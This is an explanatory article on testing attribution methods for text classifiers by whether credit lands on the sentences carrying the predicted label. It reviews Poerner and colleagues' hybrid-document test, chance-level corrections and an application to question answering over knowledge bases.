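# Testing attribution methods by whether credit lands on the sentences that carry the label

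## What attribution methods claim and what a localisation test asks

An attribution method scores each piece of a model's input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. In text classification, the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words) and the output is a label, such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. Developers use the scores to look for classifiers that reach the correct label by relying on irrelevant words. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction, so researchers need ways to test them. One way is a localisation test, which compares an attribution with the part of the input where the evidence should be. For example, a test can join sentences with different labels into a single input and check whether the credit for a label lands on the sentences that carry it.

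### Signed scores for a target class

An example review reads, "The food was cold. The staff were lovely." A sentiment classifier computes one raw score per label, called the logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution concerns one label at a time, called the target class. The scores below are invented, but a real method would return scores in this form.

| Token | Credit for "positive" | Credit for "negative" |
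|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| food | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| was | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| cold | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| staff | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| were | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| lovely | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Sum | +1.0 | +0.3 |

A plus sign means that the token raised the logit of the target class, and a minus sign means that it lowered it. The full stops get zero here. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) write an attribution method as a function $\phi(t, k, X)$, the relevance of position $t$ in text $X$ for class $k$. "Cold" is strong evidence in both columns, but it counts against one label and for the other. A method that ignored $k$ would give it the same score for both labels.

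If both logits are zero when the input is blank, the column sums are the logits, 1.0 and 0.3, and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of about 0.67. Many methods are designed so that the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on a baseline, a reference input such as a row of zeros. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats this property as the nearest thing the various methods have to a common goal.

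### How the methods compute their scores

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual attribution methods into those that use gradients, those that propagate relevance backwards and those that perturb the input. It also lists attention weights, which many people treat as an explanation of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the target logit changes when one nudges a token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. The gradient norm is the length of that vector of sensitivities. It is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the products, which brings the sign back. A plain gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, however, and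 it underrates a token whose effect has already levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the target logit and $i$ indexes the entries of the embeddings. A token's score is the sum of the attributions for its entries. In practice, a sum over a few dozen points replaces the integral; Poerner and colleagues used 50.

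**Relevance propagation.** Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target logit and works back towards the input. At each layer it splits a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass, so the total stays the same except for what the bias terms absorb. DeepLIFT uses a similar rule but distributes the difference between the logits on the input and on a baseline. DecompX, a 2023 method for transformers, splits the model's internal representations into parts for individual tokens and carries those parts through the network.

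**Perturbation and sampling.** Occlusion replaces a word with a blank and records how far the logit falls. LIME runs the model on many randomly altered versions of the text (3,000 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues), fits a linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. A token's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the output when that token is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the tokens. Calculating it exactly requires the model's output for every subset of tokens, which means 1,024 subsets for the ten tokens of the little review (counting full stops) and over a million for twenty tokens. Shapley sampling therefore averages over a random selection of orders.

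**Attention weights.** A network uses attention to mix information from different positions, and the weights record how much each position contributed. They have no sign. They are also class-agnostic, because the network computes them once for all its logits. The same weights therefore have to explain both "positive" and "negative". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) also points out that the network's earlier layers have already blended the tokens before it applies the weights. A large weight at the position of "lovely" may reflect information from other words.

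### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

One might want these scores to be faithful or plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can be either without being the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts a false account of the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

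Nobody has a list of correct scores for grading faithfulness. People cannot write one because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

It is also unclear whether a single correct list exists. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, on the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients compares the input with a starting point, called the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0) it gives each number half the credit, and with (1, 0) it gives the second number all of it. Both calculations are correct. The disagreement is large on real models. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

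So researchers mostly use one of two substitutes. The first is to ask people to mark the words that justify the label, then measure how well the high scores match the marks. *ERASER* collects seven datasets with such marks. Marks cost money to collect, which limits how many texts and subjects they cover. A more serious problem is that they record what a person would rely on, which may not be what the classifier relied on. Poerner and colleagues give an example from 20 newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussion posts. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts from the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns the name as a sign of electronics. One of the attribution methods highlighted it. The human annotator had not marked it, so a test based on the marks would count the highlight as an error.

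The second substitute is the perturbation test: remove the highly scored tokens and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues gave this idea its standard form. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

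where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model receives those tokens alone. High comprehensiveness is good, because taking away important words ought to hurt the prediction. Low sufficiency is good, because the important words ought to be enough without the rest.

Suppose the invented scores above were exactly right and the effects of the words added up. Deleting "lovely" would cut the probability of "positive" from 0.67 to 0.05, a comprehensiveness of 0.62. Keeping only "lovely" would raise the probability to 0.97, so sufficiency would be about −0.3; a negative value means the model is more confident without the other words. Since the result depends on how many tokens one removes, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example,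 uses a version that counts how often the predicted label changes and ignores changes in probability that leave the label the same.

The two substitutes can rank the same methods in opposite orders. On the movie reviews in *ERASER*, attention weights agreed best with the human marks, scoring 0.417 on a measure where random scores got 0.259. Gradients came next, then LIME at 0.280. On comprehensiveness, LIME led with 0.187, followed by gradients, then attention at 0.129. This suggests that attention is often more plausible than faithful, and DeYoung and colleagues read it the same way. The pattern doesn't hold on every dataset, since LIME led on both measures on two of the seven.

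That reading assumes that the perturbation test is sound, which it may not be. Deleting "lovely" leaves the classifier with "The food was cold. The staff were.", which is unlike the reviews it was trained on. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken sentence, and the score does not separate them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict what happens when the input is altered in ways the model saw in training. Blanking out words qualifies only if the training text included blanked-out words.

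*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds the objection that the perturbation can destroy more information for some attribution methods than for others, which may make the test unfair to some of them. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven *ERASER* datasets, but some of that lead may come from the fact that LIME computes its scores by removing words, as the test does.

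Removal tests have another problem when the model generates text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences from a prompt and checks how much of the original output remains. A language model can often produce plausible text from what it memorised in training, so the output may remain even when the model had used the removed sentence.

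### A region known in advance

A localisation test leaves the input intact. It needs a region where the evidence for a label should be, and computer vision already had such regions because large image collections come with outlines of the objects in them. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used these outlines for a test they called the pointing game. The experimenter picks an object category present in the image, such as "elephant", and computes an attribution map for it. If the highest point of the map lies on an elephant, the method scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits, calculated within each category and then averaged over categories.

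On PASCAL VOC07, a standard test set of 4,952 images, Zhang and colleagues required the peak to fall inside the object's bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it. On the larger COCO collection, they used the object's outline instead. They allowed a 15-pixel margin in both cases because some methods produce very coarse maps. Methods get no credit for covering the whole object, and the game does not test whether the classifier would have named the object correctly.

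A localisation score means little without the chance level, the score that an attribution with no information would get. On VOC07, always pointing at the centre of the image already gets 69.5%, because photographers tend to put things in the middle of the frame. LRP, applied to one of the three networks in the study, scored slightly lower, at 68.1%, and the best method reached 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another category is present. On this subset, pointing at the centre gets 42.6% and the best method gets 72.3%.

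A miss can also be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues show a failure in which the classifier had seen sinks and faucets together so often that the map for the sink highlighted the faucet. If the classifier did use the faucet to recognise the sink, the map was accurate, but it still counted as a miss in the game.

Text has no bounding boxes, and paying people to draw the equivalent would bring back human-marked words and the "Kolstad" problem. Instead, one can build the region by joining sentences from reviews with different labels, such as "The food was cold." from a negative review and "The staff were lovely." from a positive one. Each sentence is a segment, a stretch of text from a single source, and takes its source's label. For the target class "positive", the credit should land in the second segment. If the segments are equally long, a token picked at random lands there half the time. Nobody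 has to mark words, and the supply of test inputs is as large as the supply of labelled documents.

Poerner and colleagues introduced this construction for text in 2018, calling the results hybrid documents. It handles "Kolstad" well because the surname would sit inside the electronics segment, so a method that highlighted it would score a hit. It also removes no words, although a text that changes subject halfway through may be as unfamiliar to the classifier as one with missing words. Researchers have since disputed how strongly a hit indicates faithfulness.

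The construction also assumes that the strongest evidence for a label lies in text from a document with that label, though Poerner and colleagues qualify this with "on average". A label usually belongs to a whole document, and one document can contain evidence for different labels. If the little restaurant review gave four stars, a dataset would label both sentences "positive", and a method that correctly traced "negative" to the word "cold" would be marked wrong.

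## Hybrid documents and the highest-scoring word (2018)

Poerner and colleagues built their hybrid documents from two collections that differ mainly in the number of labels. The first is a set of Yelp reviews from Pennsylvania, labeled negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five, with three-star reviews dropped. The second is 20 newsgroups, where each post is labeled with the discussion group it appeared in, one of twenty. In both cases, they trained the classifiers on ordinary documents and used hybrids only at test time.

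### From shuffled sentences to a hit

The test runs as follows:

1. Split every document in the test set into sentences. Each sentence keeps the label of its document.
2. Shuffle the sentences and join them ten at a time.
3. Run the classifier on the hybrid and note the label it predicts.
4. Discard the hybrid if none of its ten sentences carries that label.
5. Compute the attribution with the predicted label as the target class, and find the word with the highest score.
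6. Count a hit if that word comes from a document with the predicted label, and a miss otherwise.

One Yelp hybrid contains "Service was excellent and food very good", then "This was a disaster", and a little later "Very clean" and "Didn't see that coming". The classifier labeled it positive. A newsgroup hybrid moves from a remark about faith to a sentence about Armenians and then to one about "quality" cars. The classifier assigned it to talk.politics.mideast, the group for Middle Eastern politics. Poerner and colleagues used the gradient norm to explain that prediction, and it gave the highest score to "denominational", which is in a different sentence from the one about Armenians, so the result was a miss. Their own method, LIMSSE, scored a hit because its highest-scoring word was in the sentence about Armenians.

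In symbols, let $f(X)$ be the label that the classifier predicts for the hybrid $X$, let $\text{rmax}(X, \phi)$ be the position of the word to which the attribution method $\phi$ gives the highest score for that label, and let $y(X, t)$ be the label of the document that supplied the word at position $t$. Then

$$\text{hit}(\phi, X) = \mathbb{I}\big[\,y(X, \text{rmax}(X, \phi)) = f(X)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A method's accuracy is its number of hits divided by the number of hybrids that survive step 4.

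The hybrid document test uses the pointing game's scoring but changes the target. In the image version, the target was an object known to be in the picture. A hybrid has no correct label as a whole, so the classifier's prediction determines the target. Each hybrid therefore tests only one label. If the prediction is "positive", credit that lands on a negative sentence counts as wrong.

Discarding hybrids in step 4 is fair to the attribution methods, because no word in a discarded hybrid could have scored a hit. On Yelp, this step removed under 0.1% of the hybrids, since ten random sentences nearly always include both labels. On 20 newsgroups, it removed 14% to 20%, depending on the classifier. Ten sentences drawn evenly from twenty groups cover about eight groups on average, which leaves about twelve absent labels that a classifier could predict by mistake. The newsgroup classifiers were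 also less accurate on ordinary documents, labelling only 71% to 74% of posts correctly, compared with 95% to 97% of Yelp reviews.

The filter misses some bad cases. Suppose a remark in a post about cars leads the classifier to predict sci.med, the medical group, and the same hybrid also contains a sentence from sci.med. The filter keeps the hybrid because the predicted label is present. An accurate attribution would point to the remark in the car post and be counted as a miss.

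### Five networks, none of them a transformer

Poerner and colleagues trained five networks on each collection. Two were recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM, which process a text word by word and keep a running memory. Learned gates control how much of the memory is kept at each step. The third was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides a five-word window along the text, computes a set of features at each position, and keeps only the highest value of each feature across the text. The other two, the quasi-GRU and quasi-LSTM (QGRU and QLSTM), compute features with a five-word window, as the CNN does, and then use gates to combine them along the text, as the recurrent networks do.

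The 2018 results below are for older networks, all of which transformers have since replaced in text classification. The results also leave out attention weights, because Poerner and colleagues considered models with built-in attention to be very specific architectures that may not suit every task.

### LIMSSE

They also tested their own method, LIMSSE (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations), which adapts LIME. LIME creates altered versions of a text by dropping random words from anywhere in it. That's harmless if the classifier only counts words, but recurrent and convolutional networks are sensitive to word order, and the random gaps give them sequences that nobody would write.

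LIMSSE therefore samples unbroken snippets. It picks a length between one and six words and a starting point, both at random, and runs the classifier on that snippet alone. After 3,000 snippets it looks for one weight per word such that the weights in each snippet add up, as nearly as possible, to the classifier's output for the snippet:

$$\hat{v}_k = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{n=1}^{3000} \big(z_n \cdot v - s(k, Z_n)\big)^2$$

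Here $Z_n$ is the $n$th snippet, $z_n$ is a list with a 1 for each word position inside the snippet and a 0 for every other position, and $s(k, Z_n)$ is the logit of class $k$. The weights in $\hat{v}_k$ are the attribution scores.

For example, suppose the logit for "positive" is 0.2 on "staff were", 2.1 on "were lovely" and 2.3 on "staff were lovely". The only weights that fit all three are 0.2 for "staff", 0 for "were" and 2.1 for "lovely".

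One variant fits the weights to the probability of the class instead of its logit. The other uses only the predicted label for each snippet, so it works with systems that return nothing else, but it loses information about how strong the evidence in a snippet was. This label-only variant did worse than the logit version throughout. On the GRU, it reached 0.81 on Yelp and 0.78 on 20 newsgroups, against 0.94 and 0.85 for the logit version.

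### How the methods scored

The table gives the share of hits for three of the five networks. "News" stands for 20 newsgroups. The gradient dot product is the same method as input times gradient in the previous section. Every method in the table explains the logit.

| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | News, GRU | News, LSTM | News, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
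| Gradient dot product | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
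| Random word | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Each Yelp figure comes from about 7,550 hybrids and each newsgroup figure from 3,000 to 3,200, so sampling error is about one percentage point and the larger gaps are real. LIMSSE, counting its logit and probability versions together, had the best score in eight of the ten combinations of network and collection. LRP and DeepLIFT were close behind and never fell below 0.78. Poerner and colleagues recommend these three methods for tasks of this kind. They call them small-context tasks, meaning that a classifier can solve them by finding and weighing short, self-contained clues.

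The qualification matters for LIMSSE, which never shows the classifier more than six words at once, so a word's score reflects its effect in a short snippet. In a hybrid, where neighbouring sentences are unrelated, this simplification probably does little harm. A second test in the same paper checks whether the credit for a verb's number falls on its subject, which may be many words away, and LIMSSE did much worse on it than LRP and DeepLIFT.

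The ranking of methods also depended on the network. The gradient dot product tied with LRP at 0.89 on the newsgroup CNN but was 20 points behind it on the newsgroup LSTM. Because the ranking changed this much between networks from the same few years, one can't assume it holds for transformers.

### What a random word scores

The bottom row of the table shows the chance level. For each hybrid, Poerner and colleagues picked a word at random and counted how often it came from a document with the predicted label. The figure on Yelp is between 0.66 and 0.70, higher than the 0.50 that having two labels might suggest.

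A random word lands in the right place more than half the time because the target is the predicted label, and the classifier tends to predict whichever label covers more of the text. In a simplified case, the labels are equally common, all sentences have the same length, and the classifier always predicts the majority label. The larger group then has 6.2 of every ten sentences on average in a ten-sentence document, so a random word is in the right place 62% of the time. The figure is higher when one label is more common, for example 69% when two thirds of the sentences come from positive reviews.

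On 20 newsgroups, if only one of ten equally long sentences carried the label, a random word would have a 10% chance of falling in it. The actual chance is about 20%, presumably because the classifier tends to predict a group that contributed two sentences or one long one.

With such different chance levels, one can't compare the Yelp and newsgroup columns directly. A simple correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

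which gives 0 to a method that does no better than a random word and 1 to a method that always hits. One can read it as the share of hybrids on which the method locates the right region, if it guesses at random on the rest. A negative score means that the method lands in the wrong sentences more often than guessing would. Within a column the correction leaves the order of the methods unchanged. Across columns it can change the picture a good deal, as the figures for the GRU show:

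| Method, on the GRU | Yelp, raw | Yelp, corrected | News, raw | News, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

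LIMSSE scores higher on Yelp (0.94) than on 20 newsgroups (0.85), but after the correction both scores are about 0.81. The gradient norm also has a higher raw score on Yelp, but it did worse there than choosing words at random. One-word occlusion scores 0.80, only 0.11 above the 0.69 for a random word.

### Why some methods missed

Poerner and colleagues attribute the gradient norm's poor results to its lack of a sign, which makes strong evidence against the target class look the same as strong evidence for it. In the restaurant review from the previous section, "cold" and "lovely" both strongly affect the "positive" logit. If the network is slightly more sensitive to "cold", the word with the highest norm is in the negative sentence.

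With two labels, the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", so the two gradients point in opposite directions and have exactly the same length. A gradient norm computed from the probability is therefore class-agnostic, as attention weights are. On Yelp this version scored between 0.57 and 0.74 on the five networks, close to the chance range of 0.66 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues had found the same problem with images two years earlier. They tried to sharpen their maps by subtracting the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", but with gradient magnitudes the two maps were identical, so the subtraction left nothing.

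The missing sign explains why a method would do no better than chance, but the GRU on Yelp scored clearly below chance, at 0.61 against 0.69. Saturation may be the cause. A hybrid classified as positive usually has many positive words, and after enough of them, each additional one barely changes the output. The gradients on those words are therefore small, and the largest gradients fall on other words. Integrated gradients should reduce this effect, and their norm did score higher, at 0.71.

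The missing sign also can't fully explain the results on 20 newsgroups, where the gradient norm scored 0.79 on the CNN but only 0.25 on the LSTM. With twenty labels, a sentence about another topic need not count strongly against the predicted label, so ignoring the sign may matter less. The LSTM seems to have a separate problem with gradients, since the gradient dot product, which has a sign, also did badly on it.

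Poerner and colleagues suggest that the gradient dot product scored lower on the LSTM than on the GRU (0.59 against 0.79) because of the LSTM's memory. Its values can grow without limit, and the network passes them through a function that flattens out for large inputs, where the gradient is close to zero even if the word was important. The GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, where the function is nearly straight. If this explanation is right, integrated gradients should have fixed the problem, but they raised the LSTM's score only to 0.60, less than Poerner and colleagues had expected. They think that 50 steps along the path may be too few, but they did not test a larger number.

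The CNN's activation function is a straight line for positive inputs, so gradients are exact within each linear piece of the network. LRP and the gradient dot product should therefore be almost the same calculation. Their scores agree to two decimals on both collections, which is evidence that the implementations are right.

Occlusion has a different weakness. It blanks out one stretch of text at a time, so it can miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose "excellent" and "lovely" give the same feature of the CNN the same high value. The CNN keeps only the highest value of each feature, so blanking out either word changes nothing and both get a score of zero. The top score then goes to some less important word. This may be why one-word occlusion scored below chance on the Yelp CNN, at 0.61 against 0.66. The wider version blanks out every run of seven words that contains a given word and averages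 the effects. It raised the score from 0.74 to 0.93 on the Yelp LSTM and from 0.61 to 0.70 on the CNN. In a hybrid, two words with the same meaning are often in different sentences, too far apart for one window to cover both.

A last source of error is the choice of which output to explain. LRP and DeepLIFT explain the logit of the predicted class. With two labels, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two logits, and the network can store the evidence in either. In the invented scores for the restaurant review, "lovely" raised the "positive" logit by 2.1 and lowered the "negative" logit by 1.5. An attribution of the first logit leaves out the second effect. Switching from the logit to the probability raised the gradient dot product's score from 0.86 to 0.95 on the Yelp CNN but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.81 on the newsgroup CNN. Poerner and colleagues think that explaining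 the logit also lowered the scores of LRP and DeepLIFT on the Yelp CNN and quasi-recurrent networks, where both scored between 0.84 and 0.89. They proposed training future two-label classifiers with a single output, so that evidence for one label is automatically evidence against the other.

### The right sentence and the right word

A hit requires only that the highest-scoring word be in a sentence with the right label, so a method that always found such a sentence and then picked a word from it at random would score 1.00.

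To test the methods on individual words, Poerner and colleagues used 188 newsgroup posts from Mohseni and Ragan's *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018). Two electrical engineers and two physicians had read posts from sci.electronics and sci.med and highlighted the words needed to recognise the topic. Poerner and colleagues kept the posts whole and unmixed, with one list of marked words for each. They left out the posts that a network misclassified (20% to 27% of them) and counted a hit if a method's highest-scoring word was on the list. Because the lists did not always match the posts (one had "rays" where the post had "x-rays"), they also accepted a word that formed the beginning or end of a listed one.

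A random word hits the target only 6% to 9% of the time here, so the smaller target accounts for some of the drop from the hybrid scores. The table therefore also gives scores corrected for each network's chance level.

| Method and network | Hybrids (news) | Marked words | Hybrids, corrected | Marked words, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, LSTM | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
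| Occlusion of one word, QLSTM | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Cell decomposition, QGRU | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Cell decomposition, LSTM | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| LRP, LSTM | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| LIMSSE, QGRU | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

LRP and LIMSSE score about as well on words as on sentences, but the top three rows of the table show much lower scores on words. One-word occlusion on the QLSTM picks the right sentence well above chance but almost never picks the right word. With only 137 to 150 posts per network, the margin of error on the marked words is six or seven points, far too small to explain these drops.

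Cell decomposition, which was new at the time, credits each word with the change in the network's memory when that word is read. This works well in an LSTM. In a QGRU, the memory at each step depends on a window of five words, and Poerner and colleagues say the method probably goes wrong because it gives all the credit to one position in the window, even if another word in it caused the change. The credit then lands a few words away, which in a hybrid document is usually still in the same sentence, so the error doesn't affect the score. The 15-pixel margin in the image version of the pointing game makes a similar allowance, but a sentence allows much more error.

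The human marks may be at fault, since they record what an engineer or a physician would rely on, and the classifiers certainly used other things. One newsgroup hybrid ended with a telephone and fax number in Dortmund that appear in three posts from comp.windows.x, a group about windowing software, and nowhere else in the collection. The LSTM assigned the hybrid to that group, and Poerner and colleagues found that both LRP and occlusion highlighted the contact details. The hybrid test counts this credit as correct, although nobody marking words about windowing software would have chosen them.

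But the objection doesn't explain why the methods differ. LRP and the gradient dot product were applied to the same LSTM on the same posts, yet LRP put its top score on a marked word 74% of the time and the gradient dot product 14%. If the LSTM had mostly relied on unmarked words, LRP should have missed the marked ones too, unless LRP itself tends to favour words that people find sensible. It is more likely that the gradient dot product gave its top scores to the wrong words. On the hybrid test, the gradient dot product scored 0.59 and LRP 0.79, which is the right order but badly understates the gap.

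### Noisy labels and the rest of the credit

Each sentence takes the label of its review, but Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a positive review may contain negative sentences and almost certainly contains neutral ones. Neutral sentences do little harm because the test uses only the highest-scoring word, and a sentence like "Didn't see that coming" is unlikely to contain the strongest word in a hybrid of ten sentences. A complaint inside a favourable review is a bigger problem. If the hybrid is classified as negative, a faithful attribution that gives the complaint the highest score counts as a miss.

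For this reason they advise against taking the absolute accuracies too seriously, though they argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That holds if the bad labels lower all the methods' accuracies about equally. Relying on a comparison seems safe enough when the gap is large, as between LRP (0.92) and the gradient norm (0.61) on the Yelp GRU, but is much less safe when the gap is as small as 0.94 against 0.92.

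Deletion tests from the same period, which removed words in order of their scores, support the ranking only in part. Leila Arras and co-workers found that LRP beat the gradient norm for a CNN on 20 newsgroups and, in a later study, for a sentiment LSTM. Marco Ancona and co-workers also tested a sentiment LSTM, but found that occlusion and the gradient dot product were among the best methods while LRP and DeepLIFT did worse, which is nearly the reverse of the hybrid results for LRP. Their version of LRP passed credit through the LSTM's gates, whereas Poerner and colleagues treated the gates as fixed weights, so the good hybrid results for LRP apply only to the fixed-weight version.

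The 2018 rule also does not take into account where the rest of the credit goes. A method that gave "lovely" 2.1 and "cold" 2.0 as evidence for "positive" would do as well as one that gave "lovely" 2.1 and "cold" −1.4. Poerner and colleagues show a Yelp hybrid on which LRP concentrates its credit on a few words and LIMSSE spreads it over many more. They call the LRP version cleaner, but both methods score a hit. Later tests address this by scoring the share of credit in the right region.

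## The test applied to question answering and to detectors of machine-written text (2019–2024)

Two later studies applied the 2018 scoring rule, one to question answering in 2019 and the other to the detection of machine-written text in 2024. Benjamin Roth, who helped design the hybrid document test, co-wrote both. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no later study that reuses the rule directly, though they may have missed some.

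The test relies on the assumption of Poerner and colleagues that the best evidence for a label lies in text carrying that label. This is easy to believe of a sentence about Armenians and the label "Middle Eastern politics", but less obvious when the label is "written by a machine".

### Real facts and fake facts

Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, studied TextKBQA, a system that fills in blanks in sentences such as "Walt Disney himself was the original voice of ___". It uses facts that share an entity with the question. These are either database entries linking a subject to an object or web sentences mentioning at least two entities. The network compares each fact with the question, gives it an attention weight, and mixes the facts' objects according to the weights. It repeats this three times (each round is called a hop),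 using the mixture to refine the question, and then picks the entity that best matches the result. An attribution here scores whole facts instead of tokens.

To build a test input for a question $q$ with facts $F$, Sydorova and colleagues draw another question at random, take its facts, and replace their subjects with the subjects from $q$. For a question about Patrick Bateman and Wall Street, a sentence about Herod dividing Judea into four kingdoms becomes one about Herod dividing Wall Street. They call the results fake facts, $F'$. The model then answers $q$ from the hybrid fact set $\hat{F} = F \cup F'$, and the attribution method scores a hit if its highest-scoring fact is real:

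$$\text{hit}(\phi, q, \hat{F}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{rmax}(\hat{F}, q, \phi) \in F \\ 0 & \text{if } \text{rmax}(\hat{F}, q, \phi) \in F' \end{cases}$$

Two checks support this rule. First, the model tries to answer the question from the fake facts alone. If it succeeds, Sydorova and colleagues discard those fake facts and draw new ones. Second, they keep only questions that the model answers correctly from the hybrid set, which leaves 2,661 of 9,309. This is stricter than the 2018 filter, which makes sense because a wrong answer could have come from either set of facts, but it means the results don't cover wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want explained.

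The study compares attention weights, LIME and input perturbation (IP). LIME runs the model on 1,000 altered fact sets, each with about half of the facts missing. IP removes one fact at a time and measures the relative fall in the answer's logit $s$:

$$\phi_{\text{IP}}(f) = \frac{s(\hat{F}) - s(\hat{F} \setminus \{f\})}{s(\hat{F})}$$

This is occlusion applied to facts. The last column of the table uses the correction for chance from the previous section.

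| Method | Hits | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, first hop | 1,849 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Attention, average | 2,081 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Attention, third hop | 2,116 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 2,271 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| IP | 2,570 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Random fact | 1,458 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Each method differs significantly from the one ranked just above it, except that average and third-hop attention do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.06). First-hop attention probably does worst because its weights measure how similar a fact is to the original question, and the fake facts share the question's subjects by design. Sydorova and colleagues suspect that 1,000 samples were too few for LIME when a question has many facts. Some questions have up to 5,500 facts, and LIME's linear model has no unique best fit when it has more weights than samples.

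The task also suits IP because a set of facts with one missing is still a normal input for this model, unlike a review with a word missing.

The fake facts are a better-founded region than the sentences used in 2018 because Sydorova and colleagues checked them against the model's behaviour, but they checked them only as a group. A fake fact whose object is another cartoon character might push the mixture towards "Mickey" without being enough to produce the answer, and an accurate attribution could then give that fact credit.

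A bigger problem is that most of the real facts are irrelevant too. For the Disney question, they include an award for *Bambi* and the film *The Opry House*, and a top score on either would count as a hit. IP's 0.97 therefore shows that it nearly always avoided the fake facts, but not how often it found the fact that supplied the answer.

### Whether people agreed with the ranking

The same paper includes a study in which 25 computer science students, researchers and IT professionals made 600 comparisons. Each comparison showed a question, an answer on which two versions of TextKBQA agreed, and the five highest-scoring facts for each version. One version was better, with an F1 score (a standard accuracy measure) of 40 against 23. Participants chose the list that explained the answer better, without knowing which version each list came from. A definite vote for the better version counted as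 1, a definite vote for the worse one as 0, and "difficult to say" as 0.5.

Average attention scored 0.386, LIME 0.476 and IP 0.524. The automatic test produced the same order, which Sydorova and colleagues take as support for it.

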